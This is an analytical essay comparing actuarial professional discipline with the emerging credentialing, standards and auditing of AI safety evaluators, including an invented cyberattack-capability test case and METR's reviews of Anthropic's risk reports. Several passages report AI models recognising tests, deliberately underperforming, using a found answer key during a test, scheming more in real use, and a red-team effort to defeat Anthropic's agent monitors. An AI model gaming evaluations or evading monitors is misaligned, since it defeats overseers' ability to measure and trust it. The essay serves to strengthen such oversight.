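Nearly all the interviewees saw some benefit in certification or accreditation, but they disagreed on who should provide it, and many suggested their own organisation. They expected regulation and customer demand to do more than personal ethics to create a profession.

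Groves and colleagues make seven recommendations. Three are about skills: practitioners should separate the skills everyone needs from specialist ones, certificates should come in separate tracks, and governments should support training. Fourth, standards bodies should write both general standards and standards for particular systems and uses. The fifth and sixth are meant to increase demand, by including companies that use AI as well as those that build it, and by showing clients how assurance helps their business as well as public accountability. Finally, they call for strong professional norms and an ethical culture.

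None of the seven is specifically about discipline, although the report says elsewhere that any certification scheme will need a way to enforce its rules against malpractice. Two interviewees thought regulators could do this. Another suggested that UKAS oversee a British scheme, but UKAS accredits organisations, so it would be an awkward body to hear complaints against individuals.

The fifteen interviewees can't represent the whole field, and Groves and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is partial and that interviewees had their own interests. The interviews are still useful because those who sell certificates and those who might buy them both doubted that a certificate would be enough.

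The study also uses "third-party" more strictly than most of the field. A third-party evaluator has no contract with the company under examination, so an outside firm that the company hires is a second party. By this definition, a consultant actuary who signs an insurer's reserve opinion is also a second party.

### Certificates already on sale

Groves and colleagues list several organisations that already offer training or credentials, so people don't have to wait for the British scheme to get a certificate. BABL AI and ForHumanity train and certify AI auditors under their own programmes. The IAPP, a privacy association, has a course and certificate in AI governance, and the International Association of Algorithmic Auditors offers training and codes of conduct.

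ISACA, an association for IT auditors, is stricter than most about entry. When it launched its Advanced in AI Audit certificate in 2025, it limited applications to people who already held a recognised audit qualification, such as its own Certified Information Systems Auditor. Holders must also follow ISACA's code of ethics, and it can investigate and discipline those who break it. In this respect ISACA is closer to the IFoA than a training company that only awards course certificates is.

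Still, an expelled certificate holder could carry on evaluating AI systems, since the law does not require a certificate for the work. Many clients would also struggle to tell which certificates are rigorous. The UK government found that the quality of existing certificates was hard to establish and that no UKAS-accredited organisation issued any of them. An interviewee with an interest in certification said that some certificates "just look nice".

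A client choosing between two certificate holders could ask the issuers how many candidates fail and how many certificates they have withdrawn for misconduct. The IFoA publishes its disciplinary decisions, so anyone can check that it punishes members. An issuer that has never withdrawn a certificate may have unusually good holders, or it may not be checking for misconduct.

### Standards, or a board to write them?

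*The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2024) argues that writing more audit standards could do harm. It proposes a permanent board to keep standards up to date.

Their main reason is the speed of change. In less than a year, ChatGPT moved from one underlying model to another and gained the ability to interpret and produce images. A standard written for the first version would not have covered much of what the last could do. The danger can also change while the model stays the same. In early 2023 programmers wrote AutoGPT, software that let existing language models carry out multi-step plans, which earlier audits had not tested for. A model that is harmless today may become more dangerous when someone combines it with a better tool for designing biological molecules.

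If a fixed test is public, its questions may end up in a model's training data, and the model can then pass without being safe. A fixed limit also gives developers a reason to get as close to it as they can. When several bodies write standards separately, nobody has the authority to withdraw the obsolete ones.

Manheim and colleagues compare their board to the Financial Accounting Standards Board, which issues guidance when a new accounting problem comes up. They prefer principles, supported by some minimum rules, and would set up working groups for fields such as medicine. They also want auditors to report a danger even if the developer fixes it before release, because a quiet repair would hide how the developer came to build an unsafe system. They would make public any confidentiality agreements that auditors have to sign, so readers know what an auditor may have been unable to tell them.

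The actuarial experience supports basing standards on principles. The FRC took about five months to turn a draft of TAS 310 into a final version, and AI developers can release several models in that time. But the FRC did not need to rewrite TAS 100 when actuaries began to use neural networks, because the duty to understand a model and explain its limitations already applied. A board could set similarly broad duties for AI evaluators and issue guidance quickly when a new kind of system raises a new question.

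The board's membership is harder to settle. Manheim and colleagues want standards set independently, but they also want a board of people who build auditing systems and perform audits, with help from regulators and industry. These people would know the work and would also be subject to the rules they set. When the FRC consulted on TAS 310, only the industry responded, but the FRC still made the final decision itself.

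The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that evaluate AI, has produced its own standard, AEF-1, which Brundage and colleagues call the first set of standards for frontier AI evaluation. They say it requires evaluators to be independent and to disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on the developer. Evaluators' payment must not depend on the result, and they should choose their own methods. Their reports should state who did the work, what it covered, and what limits the developer placed on access and publication.

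AEF-1 is closer to the actuaries' rules on conflicts and disclosure than to a technical manual. That makes it more likely to last, because a duty to disclose who paid for an evaluation won't become obsolete when a new model comes out. It is also easy to adopt, but the Forum has no counterpart to the IFoA's disciplinary tribunals.

Governments have also issued guidance. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), for third-party evaluators, comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the UK, the US and the EU. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends as much openness as possible, so that readers can judge an evaluation's quality and other evaluators can repeat it where feasible. According to a summary by the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), it makes an exception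 for details that could help someone misuse a model or spoil a test. In August 2026 the US standards agency, NIST, was seeking comments on a draft evaluation framework covering everything from simple statistical models to AI agents (ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026)).

An evaluator in late 2026 can therefore choose between several sets of guidance, much as Manheim and colleagues feared. The overlap is not a serious problem while all the guidance is voluntary and mostly asks for openness. It will matter more if a client or a court has to decide whether an evaluator's work was good enough, because the evaluator could cite whichever set is most lenient.

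### Four levels of audit

Brundage and colleagues want outside auditors to examine a developer's whole business, including its security and how it decides whether to release a model, because tests of a single model can miss dangers elsewhere in the company. They propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how closely the auditor looked.

| Level | Time and access | What the audit could find | Estimated cost |
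|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks, relying heavily on the developer's own statements | Dangerous abilities that show up in standard tests, and glaring gaps in safety policies | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months, with some access to the model's inner workings, internal records and staff | Careless practices, and test results that the developer picked to look good | $1 million or more |
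| AAL-3, high | Several years, with full access to all models and continuous monitoring | Most concealment, including large training runs that the developer did not disclose | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous checks by several independent teams, with unannounced inspections | Determined deception, as far as the monitoring technology allows | Several million dollars a year |

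They say these costs are very uncertain. They recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. In January 2026 they considered AAL-1 the highest level in current practice and the top two levels not yet feasible. They thought that with enough investment, AAL-3 might be possible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by the end of that year.

The levels would help a reader who can't judge the tests. The statement "We found no evidence that the model can assist with serious cyberattacks" means much less after three weeks of ordinary access than after months of work with internal records, and the label would make the difference obvious. TAS 100 has no such scale, so a pension trustee has to read the actuary's explanation to find out how much was checked.

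The label could also mislead. It describes the depth of the audit, so a model with an AAL-3 report could be more dangerous than one with an AAL-1 report. Developers would probably rather advertise the level than the findings.

An audit can also go out of date within days if the developer changes the model. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* points out that a system that passed last month may behave differently today, and that the same input can produce different outputs by chance. Brundage and colleagues would therefore make each certificate depend on stated conditions, such as the model version and its safety settings, and downgrade it automatically when something important changes. Actuaries follow a milder rule that requires them to state what would call for a review of a long-lasting judgement.

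### Who would audit the auditors?

The requirements for auditors would rise with the level. At AAL-1, a small team would make the usual disclosures about conflicts of interest. At AAL-2, the auditor would have to be an accredited organisation, and staff would face waiting periods when moving between auditing and the companies they audit. At AAL-3, an oversight body would receive the full reports and could inspect the audit itself.

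Individuals would have their own accreditation. The basic tier would cover AI systems, audit methods and ethics, and specialists could add endorsements in subjects such as biosecurity. People without accreditation could still do technical work in a limited role, so an audit team could use a virologist who doesn't want to become a professional auditor. A lead auditor would take responsibility for the whole audit. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the lead sign the findings, a practice that has improved results in financial auditing. Signing would also give a disciplinary body a named person to question.

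They would also create an overseer modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which the United States set up to police company auditors after the Enron accounting scandal. It would be a non-profit with government-approved standards and the power to fine auditors and withdraw their accreditation. Several governments could appoint board members, and many of the members would come from outside both the AI and auditing industries.

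Such a body would have more power over AI auditors than the FRC has over the IFoA, because it would not need the auditors' consent. It could also have a second auditor repeat a finished audit with the same access, much like the re-checks in Gujarat. But it would need legislation, and Britain tried for seven years to pass a law for a much older profession without success.

Brundage and colleagues are less definite about payment. They would forbid fees that depend on the result and limit how much an auditor can earn from one client. In other industries the limit is typically 10% or 15% of a firm's fees, which would be hard to meet here because there are so few frontier developers. A firm whose only work was auditing five of them for equal fees would get 20% of its income from each. Brundage and colleagues called for progress on other ways of paying auditors by the end of 2026. *Toward a Better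 Evaluations Ecosystem* suggests non-profit auditors funded by developers, governments and donors, with no single funder essential and no board seats for developers. That would make it easier for auditors to publish unfavourable findings, although a developer could still refuse them access the next time.

Governments could also do some of the auditing themselves. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein et al., 2024) compares nine auditing systems in other industries to decide which AI audits the state should carry out. It recommends that public bodies take a direct part in safety-critical tests that need access to a model's inner workings, because the information is sensitive and mistakes could do serious harm. Under public supervision, private auditors could examine governance and security and run tests that need only ordinary access. A large jurisdiction might need hundreds of public staff to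 do the state's part of this work.

Having civil servants test models would remove one of the main pressures on evaluators, their dependence on developers for fees. It would also reduce the need for a new profession to do the most dangerous work, because the state could supervise its own staff. But a government that wants its AI companies to succeed also has an interest in the result, so its evaluators would need protection from ministers.

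### What the law says about qualifications

Several laws and codes already call for outside evaluation or ask developers to report on it. They say little about who should do it.

| Law or code | What it asks for | Who is qualified |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Developers that sign it normally bring in independent evaluators for models that pose the most serious risks | "Adequately qualified" evaluators, who know the risk, have experience of testing models, keep information secure and agree to protect trade secrets |
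| EU Digital Services Act | The largest online platforms and search engines have a yearly independent audit | Organisations with technical competence, expertise in managing risk, and "proven objectivity and professional ethics" |
| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | Large developers publish how they use outsiders to assess catastrophic risks, and how far outside evaluators were involved | No requirement |
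| New York City's Local Law 144 | Employers that use automated hiring tools have them independently audited for bias | Anyone capable of "objective and impartial judgment" who did not help to build or use the tool and has no job with, or financial stake in, the companies involved |

Britain has no general law of this kind and leaves most AI regulation to the regulators of particular industries. Where the law doesn't require an outside evaluation, developers decide whether to have one. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), which represents leading developers, says its members use third-party assessments "where appropriate", for example to confirm their own results or to add expertise they lack.

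None of the four texts in the table requires an exam, a licence or membership of a professional body. The European code comes closest to a test of competence for people who evaluate advanced models, but the developer chooses the evaluator. The code also exempts developers that search for a qualified evaluator and can't find one. If Europe introduced a strict licence and few evaluators obtained it, developers could use this exemption more often, and fewer models would have an outside evaluation.

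The Digital Services Act is a more promising model for connecting a professional code to the law. It treats adherence to codes of practice or suitable standards as evidence of an auditor's ethics. If a future AI law did the same, evaluators who want legally required work could have a reason to follow the British code, even while it remained voluntary. But such rules can favour the biggest firms. An auditor interviewed by Groves and colleagues complained that the Act's demanding audits had in practice handed the market to the Big Four accountancy firms.

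New York's Local Law 144 shows the danger of specifying which test to run instead of who is qualified to run it. The law requires auditors to calculate how often a tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. Many of those interviewed thought this a poor measure of the risks, because a tool can treat every group equally and still be bad at choosing staff. Under TAS 100, an actuary with the same doubt about a figure would have to tell the client.

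### The actuaries' own claim to the work

Actuaries want a role in AI evaluation. The IFoA published an AI manifesto in September 2026, and its members already have guidance on data science, a binding code and a working disciplinary system. No other group that a concerned client could hire combines these with long training in uncertainty.

However, the IFoA is not a founding member of the consortium. The UK government's list of neighbouring fields that could lead into AI assurance includes cybersecurity, data science, software development, internal audit and privacy, but not actuarial work. Brundage and colleagues mention law, accounting and security-testing firms as possible auditors and leave out actuaries.

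The omission is fair for testing models. The IFoA's exams do not cover breaking a model's safeguards, and an IFoA panel would need outside help to judge whether an evaluator had tried hard enough to break them. Actuaries are better suited to the next step, working out what a test result means for the chance and cost of harm. Insurers will need this to cover AI risks, and Brundage and colleagues want governments to require frontier developers to have explicit cover before they can sell to the state. An actuary pricing that cover would have a strong reason to ask how good the evaluation was, and could set a higher premium for a model whose evaluator had tested it carelessly.

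### How the two systems compare

AI evaluators have rules similar to most of the actuaries' rules on skill and disclosure, at least on paper, but they have far fewer for dealing with people who break them.

| Actuarial mechanism | Nearest counterpart for AI evaluators | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Exams and work experience | Private certificates, and the UK consortium's skills framework | Certificates on sale; framework due in 2027 |
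| Practising certificate | The EU code's test of an "adequately qualified" evaluator | In use, but the developer chooses the evaluator |
| Reserved roles | Independent audits under the Digital Services Act and Local Law 144 | In force, but not for tests of frontier models |
| Technical standards | AEF-1, the international network's guidance and NIST's draft framework | Voluntary or in draft |
| Ethical code | The consortium's code of ethics | Due in 2027; voluntary |
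| Rules on conflicts of interest | AEF-1's rules on independence and disclosure | Voluntary |
| Duty to report misconduct by colleagues | None | – |
| Legal protection for reports to a regulator | EU whistleblower directive | In force, for breaches of the AI Act |
| Peer review | Repeating a sample of tests, as at AAL-2 | Proposed |
| Handover to a successor | None | – |
| Accreditation of employers | Accreditation of audit organisations | Proposed |
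| Independent standard-setter | An AI audit standards board | Proposed |
| Outside oversight of the professional body | A body modelled on the PCAOB, which would oversee auditors directly | Proposed |
| Complaints procedure and tribunals | None across the field; ISACA can discipline holders of its own certificate | – |
| Confidential advice, as from the ABCD | None | – |
| Shared records of past outcomes | AI Incident Database | In use, but it records harms and not evaluators' predictions |

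## Applying the actuarial rules to one AI safety evaluation: a worked case

In this invented case, a developer pays a small testing firm to test whether its new model can break into a company's computer network without human help. The firm builds ten simulated networks and lets the model attack each one five times. A successful attack takes six steps, from finding a way in to controlling the main server. The model never completes all six, and the firm's lead evaluator reports that it cannot do the task. Six months later, a team at a government institute tests the same version of the model, which succeeds in 15 of 50 runs.

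Suppose that a tribunal using the actuaries' rules had to decide whether the lead evaluator did anything wrong.

### What 0 out of 50 shows

Let p be the model's chance of success on each run, and assume that the runs are independent, so that the result of one tells us nothing about the next. The chance of 50 failures in a row is then (1 − p)^50. If p is 2%, this chance is 36%, so a model with some ability could easily fail every time. The chance falls to 5% when

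p = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 0.058

The result is therefore consistent with a success rate of up to about 5.8%, at 95% confidence. The lead evaluator has good evidence that the model succeeds less than one time in ten, but not that it succeeds less than one time in thirty. A real attacker can also try more than once. At 5.8% per attempt, 20 attempts would give about a 70% chance of at least one success.

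| Independent runs, all failures | Highest success rate at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

The runs may not be independent. The firm used only ten networks, and if the five attacks on each one always end the same way, it has ten observations instead of 50. The limit is then about 26%.

Each limit also applies only to the prompts, tools and time that the firm gave the model. The firm could repeat the same test 3,000 times, lower the limit to 0.1%, and still not know what the model could do with better elicitation.

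A model might also recognise that it is being tested and fail on purpose, and 50 deliberate failures would be hard to tell from genuine ones. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognise evaluations more often than the company believes.

### A report written to an actuary's standard

If duties like those in TAS 100 applied to the lead evaluator, the report might contain the following.

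| Heading | What the lead evaluator writes |
|---|---|
| Users | The developer commissioned this work to help it decide whether to release the model. Its customers may also rely on it. |
| Opinion | In our judgement the model cannot yet break into a company network unaided. Our confidence is low because we made little effort to improve its performance. |
| Scope | We tested one version of the model, with its safeguards switched off. We did not test whether it could help a human attacker. |
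| Data | The model failed in all 50 runs, five on each of ten networks. In nine runs it completed five of the six steps. We discarded no runs and have kept every log. |
| Assumptions | We assume that our networks resemble those of real small companies and that the model was trying to succeed. We did not test the second assumption. |
| Uncertainty | The success rate with this setup could be up to 5.8% if the runs are independent, or 26% if all attacks on the same network end alike. |
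| Elicitation | Two people spent two days improving the prompts. We gave the model standard hacking tools and two hours per run, and did no further training. |
| Access | We used the model through the developer's ordinary interface. We asked for longer runs and the developer refused. |
| Limits | More time or better tools could raise the success rate. We have not estimated by how much. |
| Reviewer | A named specialist from another firm read our draft and ten of the logs, and recommended more elicitation. We had no time left to do it. |
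| Conflicts | The developer paid a fixed fee of $90,000 and provides 30% of our income. It read a draft and asked for two changes, which we list in an appendix. It could not stop publication. |
| When to repeat | Someone should repeat the test if the developer changes the model or better tools become available. |
| Responsibility | The lead evaluator signs the report and states that it complies with the standard. |

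The nine near misses may be the most useful entry. A model that often reaches the fifth step may need only a little more time, yet it scores zero, the same as a model that gets stuck at the first step 50 times and is probably a long way from success.

None of this would take long to write, because a competent evaluator should already have the information. But some of it, such as the prompts that got the model to step five, could help an attacker. Brundage and colleagues suggest publishing summaries or redacted versions of audit reports and giving the full text to the developer's board and executives and, in some cases, regulators.

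Evaluators can also copy some existing practices. METR (2025) says its staff contributed to AEF-1 and to STREAM, a standard for the information companies should share to show that their evaluations are rigorous. STREAM currently concentrates on chemical and biological weapons, so it would not cover this test. In a March 2026 review of an Anthropic report on sabotage, METR (2026) listed its public and non-public evidence separately and noted that it had not collected its own measurements of the model specifically for that review.

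### Was the first report misconduct?

The second team spent three weeks on elicitation and gave the model ten hours per run and a new tool for keeping notes between steps. The difference between 0 and 15 successes is very unlikely to be luck. If both setups had the same success rate, all 15 successes would fall in the second team's half of the 100 runs only about once in 110,000 times. The two teams tested the model under different conditions, so the first team's limit of 5.8% may still be correct for its own setup, but its opinion that the model could not do the task was wrong.

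Suppose the lead evaluator had published the full report above and someone complained. A panel would have to decide whether the work fell significantly short of what people could reasonably expect at the time. If most firms were then spending three or four days on elicitation, two days was low, but probably not low enough to be misconduct. If the note-keeping tool came out only after the first test, nobody could blame the evaluator for not using it. Readers would also have known that confidence was low and why. The panel would probably dismiss the complaint.

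Disclosure would not excuse an opinion that had no proper basis. If other firms routinely spent three weeks on such tests, the panel might decide that two days was too short to provide that basis, especially after nine near misses. Rakow's case at Lloyd's depended on a similar question. If two days was too short, the evaluator should have reported the 50 failures and declined to say what the model could not do.

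Suppose the published report had consisted of two sentences: "The model cannot break into a company network. It failed in all 50 of our tests." The evaluator knew about the two days, the refused request for longer runs and the near misses, but left them out. A customer deciding whether to let the model work on its network could well have decided differently with that information. A panel would have good grounds for finding misconduct. It would probably impose a lighter penalty for carelessness than for omissions the developer had requested, because an evaluator who agreed to such a request would also have failed the test of integrity.

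The second team's 15 successes in 50 runs give somebody a reason to investigate, but they don't settle either case. If all 50 runs had also failed, the short report would have been just as misleading, although people would have been less likely to notice.

### Who could complain, and what a panel could find out

If the new body accepted complaints from anyone, the second team would be an obvious complainant. But that team could not tell from the short report whether the first team had done poor work or had tested a different version of the model. A junior member of the first team would know about the near misses but could lose their job for reporting them. The developer would know about the refused request but would have little reason to complain, because it got the clean result it wanted. A company that had suffered an attack might never learn which model the attacker used.

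The panel could require the lead evaluator to hand over logs, drafts, invoices and emails, because the evaluator would have agreed to its rules. It could not require anything of the developer, which would not be a member. That matters most in three situations:

- The evaluator may have quietly dropped some successful runs. The developer's servers should have a record of every run, which the panel could compare with the evaluator's 50.
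- Each side may blame the other for the omissions. The developer's emails about the draft would help to settle this.
- The panel may want someone to repeat the test. It would need the same version of the model, which the developer may have withdrawn or altered.

Evaluators could deal with much of this before they start. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement to stop developers from shopping for a favourable auditor. The same terms could require the developer to keep the tested version and its records for, say, three years and to show them to a disciplinary panel in confidence. A developer that signed and then refused would breach the contract, and the panel could note the refusal in its decision. If the developer refused to sign, the evaluator would have to disclose that in the report or turn down the work.

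Brundage and colleagues also propose legal protection for auditors and safety researchers who act in good faith, provided that auditors follow established best practices. A panel's findings could help a court decide whether an auditor had followed them.

Finding panel members would be harder than it is for actuaries. At least one of them needs to know how much elicitation was normal when the first team did its work. Most people with that knowledge work for a developer, a competitor of the firm, or the institute whose result prompted the complaint. METR, one of the best-known evaluators, has only about 35 employees (Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). A workable panel might have a lawyer as chair, an evaluator from another branch of AI testing and a lay person, with a cybersecurity specialist advising but not voting.

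They would also need evidence of normal practice collected independently of the case. The professional body could survey evaluators each year on how many days they spend on elicitation, what tools they use and how long they let models run. Without such a dated record, each side would hire its own expert to testify about what evaluators normally did at the time.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

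Real evaluators' opinions can be much broader than the one in the invented case. Anthropic argued in its August report that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning the pursuit of aims their developer did not intend. The argument has eight main claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed.

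METR's opinion on that argument appeared on 20 October 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) judged another organisation's case instead of running a fresh test, so their work was closer to a reviewing actuary's. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards or training. They also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

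| Subject | What METR disclosed | What a formal standard would add |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion | Its best guess was that the risk was low. | A common definition of "low", so that readers can compare evaluators' opinions |
| Confidence | It was not confident that the methods used would detect a higher risk. | A duty to state what further evidence would change the opinion |
| Withheld evidence | Examples missing from the public version made Anthropic's monitoring seem weaker than the public evidence suggested. | A check of those examples by someone outside both organisations |
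| Scope | The review was "relatively lightweight" and used only Anthropic's internal version of the report. | A minimum level of access for opinions on catastrophic risk, or a label such as an assurance level |
| Developer's influence | Anthropic could redact or veto the review. It redacted nothing, and METR made minor changes after its comments. | A ban on vetoes |
| Responsibility | The review has three named contributors. | A signatory who answers to a disciplinary body |

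METR already provides much of what the lead evaluator in the invented case would have to disclose. Readers can see its opinion, how weak the support for it is, and how much control Anthropic had. METR (2026) had separated its opinion from the evidence in the same way in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. It agreed with the claim but found the supporting evidence inadequate, partly because Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR relied instead on later evidence, including its own tests.

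The veto is the main problem with the October terms. Jurkovic and colleagues report that they did not change any conclusions during Anthropic's review of their draft, and there is no reason to doubt them. But when a developer can veto reviews, the public sees only the ones the developer allows. If an evaluator discloses the veto in a published review, readers learn that the developer had this power, but not whether it used it to block other reviews.

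The terms have since changed. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access" and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. The October review came out five days later but was done under the older terms. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explained that Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended significantly on what was missing. METR could also freely share its main conclusions about risk. To avoid helping other developers, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

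METR's deeper access probably let it form a better opinion, but readers had less of the evidence they needed to check it. Some of Anthropic's redactions may be justified, since details of how to speed up AI research could be dangerous if published. Actuaries face a milder version of this problem because their working papers contain clients' secrets, but disciplinary investigators can examine those papers without publishing them. An AI disciplinary body with the same right could at least check whether the redacted evidence existed and supported METR's opinion.

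A formal standard would also require a full statement of METR's ties to Anthropic. METR disclosed in an earlier report that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges adds that METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free use of their models for research, which is worth money. Some of METR's funding came through a programme that Gyges traces to a donor whose main backers are Anthropic investors. Gyges concludes that METR is not meaningfully independent and can't act as a check on the company.

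This goes further than the evidence. METR called its client's report "far from adequate", and in November it wrote in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the company's own early warning threshold by July. A captured evaluator would be unlikely to write either. But METR also agreed with Anthropic in all three reviews that the risk was low, which could mean that the risk really was low or that METR was lenient. Gyges is right that free use of a client's models should count as a financial interest. Under the actuaries' rules, METR would have to consider how all these ties would look to a fair-minded outsider, and might have to keep some staff off Anthropic's work.

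Suppose that one of the July models later turned out to be dangerously misaligned. METR's best guess would have been wrong, but METR told readers that it had little confidence in the methods and had done only a light review, so a panel would probably not find misconduct. The panel would have less to judge by than the one in the invented case, which could at least ask how many days other firms spent on elicitation. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control, and that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught a model to do well on the tests. A panel would therefore struggle to decide whether a competent evaluator should have reached a different answer, though it could decide whether METR had been candid about its evidence.

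## Objections to credentialing AI evaluators, and the replies

If experts can't say whether METR should have reached a different answer, it is hard to know what an exam for evaluators would test. Critics of credentials also worry about who would be excluded, how much developers could still control and how courts would treat a certificate. Software engineers had a similar argument about 25 years ago, and very few of them took the exam that was eventually introduced.

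### The exam that few software engineers took

The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), which campaigns for licensing, reports in *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam* (2018) that in 1998 Texas became the first US state to license software engineers. The Texas licensing board asked two professional societies, the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) and the IEEE Computer Society, to help it decide what an exam should cover. The two societies were already working together on a code of ethics, a curriculum and a description of the field's core knowledge.

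In May 1999 the ACM's council opposed licensing software engineers, calling it premature and unlikely to make software more reliable. A year later the ACM left the joint committee because it thought the committee's work had become too closely tied to licensing. According to Communications of the ACM, the association's magazine, the council had two main reasons for its opposition. Software engineers could only get a licence by becoming Professional Engineers, which meant passing exams on subjects such as fluid mechanics and thermodynamics. People would also take the licence as an authoritative statement that its holder could produce consistently reliable software, and the council thought the field's knowledge was too limited to support that claim.

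An ACM task force on software whose failure could endanger the public unanimously opposed licensing software engineers. Its chairs, John Knight and Nancy Leveson, explained why in *Should Software Engineers Be Licensed?* (Communications of the ACM). Examiners typically took three years to update a licensing exam. After legal challenges from candidates, they had also dropped every question that needed subjective marking, and the task force doubted that multiple-choice questions could test the skill involved. Nearly all states exempted company employees from licensing, and those employees wrote most of the software in question.

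Some members disagreed. One letter to Communications of the ACM argued that engineers should above all be accountable to the public, and that the ACM should have acted accordingly. Computer scientists at Rice University in Texas thought the ACM might have saved the field from a mistake.

Supporters of licensing launched a software engineering exam in 2013. NCEES, the national council that sets engineering licence exams, counted 81 candidates in five sittings and decided to withdraw the exam after April 2019. In April 2017, the exam had 15 first-time candidates, compared with 317 for chemical engineering. An NCEES director told the National Society of Professional Engineers that few software graduates were taking the general exam that came first, and that it was hard to attract candidates when state boards weren't regulating the profession.

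The clearest lesson for AI evaluators is that people rarely take a hard exam they don't need. The episode is weaker evidence on whether licensing would have made software safer, because too few engineers were licensed to compare with the rest. Knight and Leveson also listed independent inspection of software among the alternatives to licensing the people who write it. AI evaluators do this kind of inspection, so the ACM's doubts about exams apply to them, but the exemption problem it raised mostly doesn't.

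### Is there anything settled to examine?

Illinois will be the first US state to require independent audits of the largest AI developers. From 2028, each must hire an auditor every year to check its compliance with the state's AI safety law. The auditor must have "demonstrated competence" and follow generally accepted auditing standards (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (Bramwell, 2026) argues that the law describes a profession that does not exist. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026) supports that criticism. It reviewed studies of audits that cover whole AI systems and found that fewer than 5% referred to an established standard or certification.

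Many of the tests are weak too. In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare language models. Only 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results. Where designers had defined what they were measuring, almost half the definitions were of contested concepts, such as "harmlessness". Some benchmarks reuse exams written for people. A maths exam that bans calculators uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score won't show how it copes with larger ones. When two reviewers assessed the same paper, they agreed only moderately, so members of a future disciplinary panel might also disagree. The review covers papers published up to 2024, so newer tests may be better.

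Models can also behave differently when they recognise a test. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) describes how Claude Opus 4.6, during a test of web research, guessed which test it was taking, found the answer key and used it. Anthropic has also looked inside a model for signs of test recognition, and found them in about 26% of the problems in a well-known coding test but in under 1% of real conversations.

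Suppose a model schemes in 5% of test runs, and the developer considers anything up to 10% acceptable. If the model schemes 20 percentage points more often in real use, the true rate is 25%. Repeating the test would only estimate the 5% more precisely. Mixing in some realistic scenarios and averaging the results doesn't solve the problem, as Vishwarupe and colleagues prove with an example. One model behaves perfectly in every test and badly in every realistic scenario, while another behaves well half the time in both. With equal numbers of tests and realistic scenarios, both models score 50%. The evaluator therefore has to measure the two conditions separately and compare them.

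It is unclear how much a model's suspicion that it is being tested matters in practice. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises mixed results. In one study, adding or removing a model's thoughts about being tested changed how often it acted covertly. In another, doing so had at most a small effect on the answers of open-weight reasoning models. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) points out that some tasks may look like tests even in real use. A model would then be equally suspicious in both settings, and the test would still be a fair guide to its behaviour.

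These findings count heavily against any certificate implying that its holder can tell whether a model is safe, but they also provide material for a more modest exam. Evaluators should know that one success proves a model can do something under test conditions, that 50 failures don't prove it can't, and that good behaviour in tests may not carry over to real use. An exam could give candidates a set of results and ask which conclusions follow. Someone who passed might still miss a dangerous ability, but would be less likely to overstate what the tests had shown.

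### Can a syllabus keep up?

Krywko writes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. A certificate adds further delay, because somebody has to turn the methods into a syllabus. One practitioner told Groves and colleagues that a certificate must be general enough to survive rapid change, but "precise enough that it actually has any meaning at all".

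A syllabus written in January 2026 would already have a large gap. Brundage and colleagues wrote that month that outsiders mostly tested models through an ordinary interface. In March, a METR employee began a three-week attempt to defeat some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, call this the first "embedded assessment", meaning one in which outsiders get access similar to an employee's. By September the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI had committed to hosting such assessments. Evaluators now need to know how to interview staff and read incident reports as well as test models.

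A code of conduct would go out of date more slowly than technical material, because the duty to disclose who paid applies whatever testing methods the evaluator uses. Groves and colleagues recommend separate certificate tracks, which would let an issuer rewrite the technical material on AI agents without changing the material on hiring software.

Certificates should also expire quickly. Knight and Leveson worried that most engineering licences lasted for life, so someone who had learned nothing since 1970 could still hold one. An evaluator's technical certificate might need a short new test every year. This would burden a small profession, because the people best able to write the test are also most needed for evaluations. The speed of change is therefore a good reason to keep the syllabus short, but not to go without a code of conduct.

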